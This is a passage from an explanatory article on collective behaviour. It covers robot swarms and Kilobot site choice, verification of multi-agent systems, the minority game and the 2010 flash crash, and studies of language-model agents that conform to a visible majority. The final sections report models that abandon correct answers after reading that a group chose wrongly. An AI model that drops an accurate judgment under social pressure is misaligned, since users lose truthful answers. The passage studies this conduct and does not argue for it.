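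Li and colleagues also tested a prediction for robots with added contact sensors, which cut a robot's speed by about 70 percent when neighbors press against it. Slower robots collect more neighbors, which slows them further. The team used one curve for each effect to calculate where the two should balance and the group should settle. In experiments with ten weakly magnetic robots, the average number of neighbors matched the calculation.

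Robots that gather as predicted may still fail at their task. The team placed a box among the 30 robots to see whether a clump would push it away. Over 12 minutes, strongly magnetic groups moved the box a median of 7.9 centimeters, compared with 0.9 centimeters for weakly magnetic ones. In simulations, 76 of 100 strongly magnetic groups pushed the box to the edge of the arena. The other 24 formed a clump, as the theory predicts, but in a place where it never touched the box.

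### One hundred robots choose a site

The gathering theorem covers where a group ends up, but not when. In *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016) tried to predict both for a swarm choosing the better of two sites. Kilobots are cheap robots 3.3 centimeters across. They move by vibration, at up to 1 centimeter per second, and exchange infrared messages over about 20 centimeters.

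The robots started in a nest in the middle of an arena, with site *a* at one end and site *b* at the other. Beacons under the floor transmitted the quality of each site, which was 1 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*. At the start, 50 robots favored each site. Each robot visited the site it favored, measured its quality, returned to the nest and advertised the site while wandering among the other robots. It advertised for a time in proportion to the site's quality, averaging 8.4 minutes for *a* and 4.2 minutes for *b*. The robot then used the opinions of nearby advertisers to decide which site to favor next.

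The Kilobots used the majority rule from the opinion models described earlier, but without noise and with each robot counting its own view along with its neighbors'. In a tie, a robot kept its current view. Under the alternative, the voter rule, a robot copies one neighbor at random. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo had earlier combined the voter rule with the same quality-dependent advertising in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*.

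To predict the outcome, Valentini and colleagues wrote *rate equations*, which give the speed at which robots pass from one state to another. Let d_a and d_b be the shares of the swarm advertising each site, and e_a and e_b the shares exploring each site. Then

rate of change of d_a = σ e_a − α d_a

rate of change of d_b = σ e_b − β d_b

rate of change of e_a = p_aa α d_a + p_ba β d_b − σ e_a

rate of change of e_b = p_ab α d_a + p_bb β d_b − σ e_b.

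Here explorers return at rate σ, which corresponds to an average trip of 6.07 minutes. Robots stop advertising site *a* at rate α = 1/8.4 per minute and site *b* at rate β = 1/4.2 per minute. The decision rule determines the four probabilities. For example, p_ab is the chance that a robot favoring *a* switches to *b* when it decides, and p_aa is the chance that it stays with *a*. In a group of three, that robot switches only if both neighbors advertise *b*. If a share s of all advertisers favors *a*, then p_ab = (1 − s)² and p_ba = s². This is a mean-field calculation because s is the average for the entire nest.

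Suppose that 50 robots favor each site and have settled into their routines. About 58 percent of the robots favoring *a* are advertising at any moment, compared with 41 percent of those favoring *b*, so 59 percent of the advertisers favor *a*. In groups of three, a robot favoring *b* has a 34 percent chance of switching at each decision, and a robot favoring *a* has a 17 percent chance. Robots favoring *b* also decide more often, because their cycle takes 10.3 minutes, compared with 14.5 for robots favoring *a*.

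According to the equations, the swarm always reaches full agreement, but not necessarily on the better site. With groups of three, the switches in each direction balance when about 26 percent of the swarm favors *a*. This balance is unstable, so a swarm that starts with too few supporters of *a* will settle on *b*. Larger groups decide faster but need more initial support for *a*. Under the voter rule, an infinitely large swarm would always choose the better site. In simulations of 100 robots, however, the voter rule took nearly twice as long as the majority rule when one site was twice as good as the other, and up to 20 times as long when the sites were almost equal. Valentini and colleagues didn't make this comparison with physical robots.

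The study included 20 experiments of 90 minutes each. In ten of them, a robot could consult up to four neighbors, and in the other ten up to 24, though it rarely found that many. Counting the robot itself, the groups averaged 4.4 and 8.6 members. A broad majority favored the better site at the end of every run. The larger groups were faster, as predicted. They took an estimated 55 to 69 minutes to reach 90 percent agreement, compared with 66 to 80 minutes for the smaller groups. Full agreement was rare, partly because some robots broke down or could not steer well enough to reach the sites. The accuracy test was fairly easy, since one site was twice as good and the opinions started out evenly split.

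The robots took about three times as long as the equations predicted, plus an initial delay of about 8.4 minutes. The delay arose because the robots began by treating both sites as equally good and had to visit them first. Valentini and colleagues conjectured that the rest of the slowdown arose because robots got in each other's way and mixed less thoroughly than the equations assume. When they multiplied the predicted times by three and added the delay, the predictions no longer differed significantly from the experiments. But they had chosen the factor by hand to fit those same experiments, so the agreement does not show that the method can predict speed. They expected other settings to need other factors.

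They also simulated the random decisions of 100 individual robots, which reproduced the differences between runs as well as the average. This simulation needed the same stretching, so the small size of the swarm does not explain the slowdown. The simulation still assumed that the robots mix perfectly. If robots advertise too briefly to mix, the swarm may break up into clusters of robots that favor the same option and never reach a decision, even though the equations still predict agreement.

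Other experiments suggest that poor mixing matters less for predicting the final state. *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a kilobot swarm* (2023) compared moving Kilobots with models in which every robot can hear every other. The Kilobots reached similarly high levels of agreement despite their short communication range, because they carried information with them as they moved.

In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025), a swarm has decided when 75 percent of the robots choose the same option, and decision speed is the average time to reach that point. The average excludes runs that never reach it, so a swarm that often fails to decide could still appear fast if speed were the only measure reported. The study addresses this by also measuring accuracy, in which undecided runs count as failures, and cohesion, the lead of one option over the other as a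 share of the swarm.

### Guarantees for any number of robots

The results so far concern what is likely, but for safety a designer may want to know that something can never happen, such as two robots entering a narrow passage at once, whatever the order of events. In *model checking*, a computer tests this by examining every state that the system can reach. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. A Kilobot in the site experiment has four main states, so 100 of them have 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, combinations. Even a complete check of 100 robots would not prove anything about 101 robots, and Kouvaros (2015), in *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems*, points out that designers often do not know how many agents a system will have.

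*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) addressed both difficulties with a *cutoff*, a number of agents such that checking one system of that size gives the answer for systems of any size. Suppose a robot may enter the passage whenever it sees nobody inside. If two robots look at the same moment, both may enter, so two robots are enough to reveal the fault. To prove that a corrected rule is safe, the designer must also show that adding robots cannot cause anything that could not happen in the small system.

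Kouvaros and Lomuscio do this by matching the behavior of every larger system with that of the cutoff system. They can ignore steps that don't affect the property being checked, so the two systems need not match step for step. The properties can concern what happens over time and what agents know, for instance whether a robot entering the passage knows that the passage is empty. Their *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* extends the approach to a wider class of systems.

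Some systems have no cutoff. If robots pair off permanently, every robot can find a partner only when the number of robots is even, so checking a small group cannot settle the question for all larger ones. Other properties hold only above a minimum group size, such as the ability to move a load that is too heavy for two robots. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) therefore examines whether a cutoff exists at all, for networks whose members interact in pairs. It also notes that checking all sizes at once is sometimes easier than checking one given size.

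*Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) reports that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly for every swarm. It gives cutoff procedures for three classes of systems, which differ in how agents interact with each other and with their environment. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, considers agents that join and leave while the system is running.

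In another extension, *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, calculates the largest share of faulty agents that a system can contain and still satisfy a requirement, whatever its total size. This share is a bound, like the limit of five rioters in Granovetter's square.

Whether these methods work on a swarm can depend on the timing of its robots. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied robots that move around a ring with any number of positions. A computer can always determine whether an algorithm is safe if all the robots act in step. When each robot acts at its own pace, no procedure can do this for every algorithm, though it is possible for a particular class of them. Errors in proofs written by hand partly motivated the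 study.

The gathering particles and the Kilobots both act at random, so the useful questions about them concern probabilities. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano showed that the probabilistic version of the problem is also undecidable in general. They offer a partial procedure that counts how many agents are in each state instead of following each one, though it may fail to give an answer. For 100 robots with four possible states each, counting reduces about 10⁶⁰ combinations to 176,851.

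All these methods need a precise description of the agent, usually a short list of states and permitted moves. The magnetic robots have no such list because their positions and speeds vary continuously. A robot controlled by a language model would not have one either, since its next action can depend on any detail of a long text. To apply these methods to it, someone would first have to restrict it to a small set of states and moves and ensure that the language model could not override the restriction.

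## Trading agents: a solved game and the crash of May 2010

Physicists have solved one toy market, the *minority game*, almost completely because its agents have short, explicit rules. The game grew out of a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded. If everybody expects a crowd, nobody goes, and the expectation is wrong. Markets can work similarly, since it is better to sell when most others want to buy. But on May 6, 2010, the American stock market fell and recovered within minutes, in a way the minority game cannot reproduce.

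### One round with five agents

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang (1997) gave the puzzle exact rules. In each round, an odd number N of agents independently choose one of two sides, and everyone on the smaller side wins a point. The agents know only which side won each of the last M rounds. A *strategy* is a table that lists a choice for every possible history of M rounds. When M is 3, there are 8 histories and 2⁸ = 256 possible tables.

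Each agent draws a few tables at random, usually two, and keeps them for the whole game. After every round, it gives a virtual point to each of its tables that listed the winning side, including any it did not use. In the next round, it uses the table with the most virtual points and breaks ties with a coin toss.

In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues describe the two sides as buyers and sellers of a widget. The smaller side does well. For example, if sellers outnumber buyers, the price is low, which benefits the buyers.

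Suppose five agents remember two rounds. Sellers won the first and buyers won the second. Each agent looks up this history in both of its tables. The virtual points so far are in brackets.

| Agent | First table | Second table | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buy (6) | sell (4) | buy |
| 2 | buy (5) | buy (3) | buy |
| 3 | buy (7) | sell (6) | buy |
| 4 | sell (5) | buy (2) | sell |
| 5 | sell (4) | sell (3) | sell |

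Three agents buy and two sell, so the sellers, agents 4 and 5, win. Every table that listed "sell" gains a virtual point. Agent 3's two tables are now tied at 7, so it will toss a coin in the next round.

Agent 3's second table got a point for selling, but if agent 3 had sold, there would have been three sellers and two buyers, and the sellers would have lost. The table got the point because the agents score their tables as if their own choices had no effect on the result.

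### Two regimes and the point between them

Let D be the number of buyers minus the number of sellers. D is close to zero on average, so researchers measure its fluctuations by σ², the long-run average of D². The smaller side has (N − |D|)/2 members, so smaller fluctuations mean more winners. If every agent chose a side by tossing a coin, σ²/N would be 1.

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated 101 agents with different lengths of memory, running each version 32 times. Agents with short memories did far worse than coin tossers, and the results varied widely between runs. Agents that remembered six rounds did best, and better than coin tossers. With longer memories, the fluctuations slowly rose back toward the coin-tossing level. When Savit and colleagues also varied the number of agents, the results fell on nearly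 the same curve, provided that they plotted σ²/N against

α = 2^M / N,

the number of distinguishable histories divided by the number of agents. This ratio is the control parameter.

Savit's group also explained the large swings at low α. When a history first occurs, the agents split about evenly. If the sellers narrowly win, every table that lists "sell" for this history gains a point, and when the same history returns, agents that have such a table tend to use it. Only a quarter of agents have "buy" in both tables, so about three-quarters of the group sells. In a group of 1,001, this leaves about 250 winners, compared with about 488 if everyone tossed coins. The buyers' victory then evens out the scores, and the cycle starts again. Manuca and colleagues compare these swings to fads. With a longer memory, many other histories occur before the same one returns, so the gaps between scores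 grow and one point seldom changes which table an agent uses.

At high α, agents rarely have similar tables, so they act almost independently. At intermediate α, according to Moro's *The Minority Game*, they tend to form two crowds that use opposite tables, so their choices largely cancel out.

Savit and colleagues placed the minimum of σ²/N near α = 0.5, but they used only whole-number memories, which give few values of α for any one group size. Manuca and colleagues later found a way to simulate the values in between and placed the minimum closer to 1/3. In *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, Challet and Marsili located the transition at about 0.34, using an order parameter that measures how well the last M results predict the next winner. It is zero below the transition because buyers and sellers win equally often after every history, and nonzero above it because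 one side wins more often after some histories.

In the simulations, the share of agents that always use the same table also appeared to jump at this point, from zero to a substantial fraction. Predictability grows gradually from zero, so the transition can look continuous or discontinuous depending on which order parameter is measured.

For agents that remember six rounds, the critical group size is 64/0.34, or about 190. Groups of 150 and 250 would therefore be in different regimes, even though their members follow the same rule. The larger group would also seem harder to exploit. Economists call a market efficient when past prices give no usable information about future ones, and the game is efficient above the critical size, where the group wastes the most points. Savit and colleagues found that when 101 agents remembered four rounds, the last four results were useless for predicting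 the next one. The last five were informative, but the agents could not remember that far back.

### What the solution assumes

Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, derived the critical value, 0.33740, from the individual rule. They first showed that the agents' learning steadily lowers a quantity H, which measures how predictable the market is. H is calculated by averaging D after each history, squaring each average, and averaging the squares over all the histories. The agents therefore end up minimizing predictability, although each is only trying to win. Minimizing predictability is not the same as minimizing their collective losses, σ².

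The long-run state of the game is the state with the lowest H. Challet and colleagues found it for typical random tables using a method that physicists had developed for *spin glasses*, magnetic materials in which the atoms interact in fixed but random ways. The lowest H is positive when α is above 0.33740 and zero otherwise.

The derivation assumes that the numbers of agents and histories are both extremely large, that the tables are random and never change, and that agents affect one another only through the total, D. This last assumption makes mean-field theory natural here, whereas it was only a rough approximation for Granovetter's rioters, who paid more attention to their friends. Challet and colleagues also replaced the real history with one drawn at random in each round. Moro reports simulations in which this did not change σ² or the order parameter but removed the regular cycles.

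Another assumption is that agents ignore their own effect on the result, as agent 3 did. Agents that take this effect into account produce much smaller fluctuations, even when each is one among thousands. Below the transition, even an infinitesimal bonus for the table in use reduces σ²/N by a finite amount. A tiny error in the individual rule can thus cause a large error in the group prediction, however large the group is.

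Below the transition, the outcome also depends on the tables' starting scores. In simulations Moro describes, the large swings disappeared when each agent gave one of its tables a head start of 100 points. Slowly changing the number of agents in this regime produces hysteresis, as in Granovetter's bell-curve crowd. Above the transition, the starting scores do not matter in the long run, and the theory predicts the fluctuations accurately.

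### Thirteen minutes in May

The official account of the 2010 crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index. The E-mini trades only electronically, and each contract was worth about $50,000.

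At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell many times a second, were among the first buyers. CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) describes the feedback that the regulators identified, in which the program sold more as trading volume rose. High volume usually suggests that a market can absorb large orders, but volume also rises when traders quickly resell the same contracts to one another.

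By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,600 a minute, and prices had fallen rapidly. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Its system does this when a cascade of stop orders, which traders set in advance to sell if the price falls to a certain level, would move the price by more than 6 index points. During a pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders but cannot trade. An auction then sets a new starting price. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and soon began to recover.

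Many individual stocks and funds kept falling after the pause, partly because of small investors' stop orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to where it had started and most securities had recovered. The timing suggests that the pause helped the E-mini, but it is impossible to tell from a single crash what would have happened without the pause.

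### The traders' rules during the crash

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the trades of more than 15,000 accounts on May 6 and the three days before it. They identified traders who bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and classified the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The high-frequency traders made up 34 percent of trading volume on the three earlier days and 29 percent on the day of the crash.

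The researchers then measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders, the most active group, tended to buy while the price was rising and sell while it was falling. This pattern held during the crash on May 6, even though the market as a whole behaved very differently. Market makers normally did the opposite, but their behavior changed during the crash. The measurement does not establish cause and effect, because prices and holdings influence each other.

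The records also suggest a rough limit on how much the intermediaries could absorb. On any of the four days, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. At its average rate, the selling program would have filled both groups' capacity in a little over two minutes. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. Someone who knew these limits could have predicted that the intermediaries would not absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts, but not how far the price would have to drop before others bought.

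Most of the remaining contracts went to traders who could hold larger positions, probably because many of them were selling the corresponding shares at the same time. This spread the selling pressure from futures to stocks.

The minority game lacks several of these ingredients. Manuca and colleagues give their agents unlimited money and widgets, so none can run out of capacity. Every agent must trade exactly one unit in each round, so no single agent can dominate the market and buyers cannot withdraw. Moro notes that the game does not model the price itself. It also has only one market, so a fall cannot spread to another.

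Even the central rule, that traders gain by being in the minority, may not fit the fastest traders. In the days before the crash, prices typically rose in the second after high-frequency traders bought, and stayed higher for the next 20 seconds. These traders seem to have profited by buying or selling just before others did the same. The solution also describes averages over thousands of rounds, while the fall in the E-mini lasted about 13 minutes. Adding limits, prices and large traders would make the model more realistic, but the existing solution would no longer apply.

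### A disputed warning signal

The dispute over whether anyone could have seen the crash coming centered on VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading), a measure of how one-sided trading is. The calculation divides trades into batches of equal volume, estimates how much of each batch came from buyers and how much from sellers, and averages the imbalance over recent batches. If 7,000 of the 10,000 contracts in a batch came from sellers and 3,000 from buyers, the imbalance is 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. When trading speeds up, the batches fill faster and the measure updates more often.

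One-sided trading is dangerous for market makers because they may be buying from people who know the price is about to fall. Market makers who notice their losses may stop trading, leaving few buyers. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* calls such one-sided trading "toxic" and presents VPIN as a useful indicator of the short-term volatility it causes. In *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) reported that toxicity, as measured by VPIN, rose in the hours and days before the crash.

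Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found instead that VPIN reached its record high after the crash and was a poor predictor of short-run volatility. They attributed what predictive power it had mainly to a mechanical link with trading intensity. Easley and colleagues had already responded to an earlier version of this critique in *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A Comment* (2012). They rejected the findings and wrote that the critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate".

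Part of the disagreement is over how to classify trades as purchases or sales, which depends on whether the buyer or the seller initiated the trade. VPIN's method estimates the split for a whole batch of trades at once. In *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2015) checked this method against a more accurate classification based on E-mini quotes and trades. It performed worse than a standard rule that uses the direction of price changes. They concluded that VPIN predicts volatility only because rising volatility causes systematic errors in the classification.

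This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because it tests the classification method that VPIN's developers recommend. If it is right, VPIN mostly restates information about volume and volatility that traders already had. Those simpler measures gave little warning either. Kirilenko and colleagues found nothing abnormal in stock market volatility on the three days before the crash, although it was already unusually high on May 6 when the selling program started. A single crash also cannot show how often an indicator raises a false alarm. Andersen and Bondarenko thought other measures of buying and selling pressure might still help detect stress as it happens, but advised against adopting any before comparing it thoroughly with suitable benchmarks.

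## Language-model agents that follow a visible majority

Agents in the minority game win by choosing what most others do not. Language-model agents that can see each other's choices tend to join the majority instead, even when nothing depends on the choice. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) measured how strongly a single agent follows the majority, then used the theory of magnets to calculate what a whole group would do. They first posted the study in 2024, and *Science Advances* published it in 2026.

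### A choice between k and z

The researchers filled each group with copies of one language model and gave half of them one opinion and half the other. At each step of the simulation, they picked an agent at random and sent it a list of the other agents, described as its friends, with each one's current opinion. They asked the agent which opinion it wanted to support, without mentioning agreement or offering a reward. The agents had no memory, and the list left out the agent's own opinion. A round had as many steps as there were agents, so each agent answered once per round on average. The basic runs lasted ten rounds.

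The two opinions were called k and z. Meaningful words would have biased the choice, since models strongly preferred "yes" when choosing between "yes" and "no". A model may also slightly prefer one letter, so the researchers kept swapping the two names at random to cancel this out.

With 50 agents, groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved clearly toward agreement but did not reach it in ten rounds.

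To explain these differences, De Marzo and colleagues measured the individual rule. Let m be the average opinion, counting supporters of one option as +1 and supporters of the other as −1. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, m is 0.2. An agent that sees an average opinion of m chooses the first option with a probability of approximately

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which they call the *majority force*, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin. If the others are split 60 to 40, an agent joins the majority 65 percent of the time at β = 1.5 and 82 percent of the time at β = 3.75. Because the agents have no memory, the same rule applies whether the list describes a running group or one that a researcher made up.

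### The magnet calculation

The agent that the simulation picks has, on average, the opinion m before it answers. Its average opinion afterwards is P(m) − [1 − P(m)], which equals tanh(βm). The group's average opinion therefore rises when tanh(βm) is greater than m, falls when it is smaller, and stays the same when

m = tanh(βm).

An even split, m = 0, always solves this equation, but it lasts only if small leads die out. For small m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so a small lead grows if β is above the critical value of 1 and shrinks if β is below it. For example, a lead of 0.01 draws new answers toward a lead of 0.015 if β is 1.5, but toward only 0.008 if β is 0.8.

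Substituting a guess for m into the right side of the equation, then repeating with each result, shows where the lead stops growing at β = 1.5. Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.64, 0.74, 0.80 and eventually 0.86, so about 93 percent of the agents support the same option. At β = 1.1 the lead is only 0.50, and it shrinks to zero as β falls to 1. The transition is continuous, as in the opinion model with three contacts, but the control parameter is β instead of noise.

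Physicists call this the Curie–Weiss model, a version of the Ising model in which every atom interacts equally with every other. A mean-field calculation solves it, and this suits these agents because each one sees almost exactly the population average. The calculation would be less accurate for agents that see only their own contacts.

### From a majority to full agreement

A group with a stable majority can still have dissenters. At β = 1.5, about 7 percent of the agents support the minority option at any moment, though not always the same ones. In a group of 50, that is three or four agents, and a few percent of the time there are none by chance. In a group of 500, it is about 35 agents, and they practically never all switch to the majority at once.

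When everybody else agrees, an agent dissents with probability 1 − P(1), which is about e^(−2β) when β is large. The expected number of dissenters is then about N e^(−2β), which falls to one when β is ½ ln N. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derived it from the random fluctuations of m, and it gives three regimes.

| Majority force β | Range for 50 agents | Range for 1,000 agents | What the group does |
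|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | below 1 | below 1 | No lasting majority forms |
| Between 1 and ½ ln N | 1 to 2.0 | 1 to 3.5 | A majority lasts, with dissenters |
| Above ½ ln N | above 2.0 | above 3.5 | Everyone soon agrees |

The time to full agreement grows logarithmically with the group's size above ½ ln N but exponentially below it, so a large group below this threshold will not fully agree within any reasonable period.

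The change at β = 1 is a phase transition, but the one at ½ ln N is a finite-size effect, since no finite β would remove every dissenter from an infinite group. The value ½ ln N is also approximate, because the researchers drop a factor of 2 from the ½ ln(2N) that the derivation gives. Dropping it lowers the threshold by only 0.35 but doubles the size of the largest group that a given β appears able to keep in agreement.

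### Critical group sizes

A larger group needs a stronger majority force, β, to agree, but for most of the models β fell as the group grew. The *critical group size* is the size at which β falls to the minimum needed for agreement. De Marzo and colleagues put it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the minimum at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports the same sizes from the published article.

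The researchers also measured how long groups took to agree. For GPT-4 Turbo, the times grew slowly with group size and matched those of a Curie–Weiss magnet with β = 3.75. For Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, the times rose steeply near the critical sizes. This steep rise is good evidence for the theory because the researchers calculated the critical sizes from β, not from the times. There is less evidence for the largest groups, with only three runs of GPT-4 Turbo at 500 agents and one at 1,000.

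However, the magnet theory does not determine how β changes with group size. To find that GPT-4o groups stop agreeing at about 80 agents, researchers have to measure β with lists of about 80 agents. If they measured it only in small groups and assumed it was constant, they would overestimate the limit. In Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo said that researchers can forecast a group's behavior from a single number measured for its model, but that number applies only to one group size and one prompt. Measuring β at a new size still takes much less computation than running the group, because it requires only single answers.

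The formula also has exceptions. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model obeyed the same law, but the preprint excludes GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went against small majorities to some extent. The researchers tried five wordings of the prompt on three models. For Llama 3 70B, two wordings gave a very different response that the formula does not describe well, and one caused a smaller discrepancy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The formula also failed when the options were "yes" and "no", even when the researchers swapped the names.

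More capable models generally had larger critical sizes. De Marzo and colleagues fitted an exponential curve relating critical size to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used at most eight models for the fit, leaving out Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to test at different group sizes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which they had only a lower limit on the critical size. Other ability tests gave similar curves.

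The same graph includes humans, with a critical size of about 200. This is Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships one person can maintain, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar derived from the brain sizes of primates. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, gives AI a Dunbar number of about 1,000. But Dunbar's number counts relationships that people keep up over years, while the AI figure is how many entries a list can have before copies of a program stop giving the same answer. ScienceAlert notes that Dunbar's limit is debated and that people coordinate through language, institutions and shared goals, which these agents lacked.

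In one simulation, 150 Llama 3 70B agents had ten rounds to agree. Whenever a group failed, the researchers moved the supporters of each option into separate groups and repeated the process. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one with 25 members did so quickly. This resembles human society less than it appears to, because the agents did not choose to split up.

### Why larger groups weakened the pull

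De Marzo and colleagues tested whether models follow the majority less in larger groups because they lose count. They asked models which letter was more common in a string of k's and z's, where each letter made up 40 to 60 percent of the string. With 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76 percent. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the majority even in groups of 20. The researchers concluded that the social wording of the original prompt, rather than a failure to count, made the models follow the majority less.

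Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurements of β with the same prompt and reached a different conclusion. When Itkin added the number of supporters on each side to the prompt, GPT-4o's β no longer fell with group size, so Itkin attributed the fall to the step of turning a list into a count. But GPT-4o also showed no decline when Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common. Both results make sense if GPT-4o can count a long list on request but does not do so reliably when asked to choose an opinion to support. In that case, whether a large group holds together could depend on whether the prompt includes a sentence giving the count.

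Group size may also matter in other ways if the agents never see a list of the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) studied how size affects agents that meet in pairs.

### What newer models do

All ten models in the original study date from 2023 and 2024, and the fall in β with group size may be largely specific to that generation. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested nine mostly newer models in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), and varied the group size for three of them, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. For these three, β stayed about the same or rose slightly as the group grew from 20 to 500 agents.

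Itkin found a similar difference between generations. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, β was at the highest value the test could measure at every group size. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9, while β fell for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. Itkin describes the models whose β didn't fall as having an infinite critical size, but defines the critical size as the size at which β drops to 1. No majority lasts when β is below 1. This definition matters for DeepSeek. If β stays at 1.9, about 97 percent of the agents will support the same option in a group of any size. But ½ ln N passes 1.9 at about 45 agents, so larger groups will usually contain dissenters, about 27 in a group of 1,000.

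More recent models also follow a unanimous group, though nobody has yet measured their full response curve. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a gap in a sentence by choosing from four words, first on its own and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all chosen the same word, which was always the less popular of two candidates. If the model sometimes chose that word on its own, seeing one other participant choose it raised the word's share of the model's answers by 22 percentage points on average, and seeing ten choose it raised the share by 49. With ten others, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models hardly ever adopted the word if it would have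 given the sentence a very different meaning.

These results don't quite fit the tanh formula. A unanimous group has m = 1 whatever its size, so with a constant β, one participant should have as much influence as ten. In the experiment, influence grew as the number of participants rose to five, then changed little. An agent's rule may depend on the number of others as well as their average opinion, at least when the group is very small. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou studied only single answers and did not simulate a group.

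### When the answer matters

The link between capability and following the majority can reverse when there is a right answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the largest models followed a wrong majority 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for the smallest. This need not contradict the original study. Joining the majority is a sensible way to settle an arbitrary choice, and more capable models may be better at recognizing when a question has a right answer instead. However, Dolan describes another study by De Marzo's group, in which models that judged the lengths of lines perfectly on their own began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had done so.

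De Marzo told Dolan that goals or rewards should make coordination easier. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) suggests that a goal alone is not enough. Berdoz and his colleagues gave groups of Qwen3 agents random numbers between 0 and 50 and told them to agree on one of those numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals, and voted on whether to stop. Although all the agents were trying to agree, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with 16.

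These groups failed at sizes where most models should easily agree on k or z, so a majority force measured on those two arbitrary letters would not have predicted their results. The models were fairly small, with 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the larger one succeeded much more often (67.4 percent against 15.8). The task was also harder, because the agents had many options instead of two, could all change their proposals at once, and had to recognize that they had agreed. The larger model's success rate was 75.4 percent when the prompt did not mention that some agents might be malicious and 59.1 percent when it did, although no malicious agents were present in either case.

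### Agreement on the less preferred option

The choice between k and z has no bad outcome. To study groups that can settle on one, De Marzo and colleagues used 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Models have preferences between these, so the researchers added a bias h to the formula:

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

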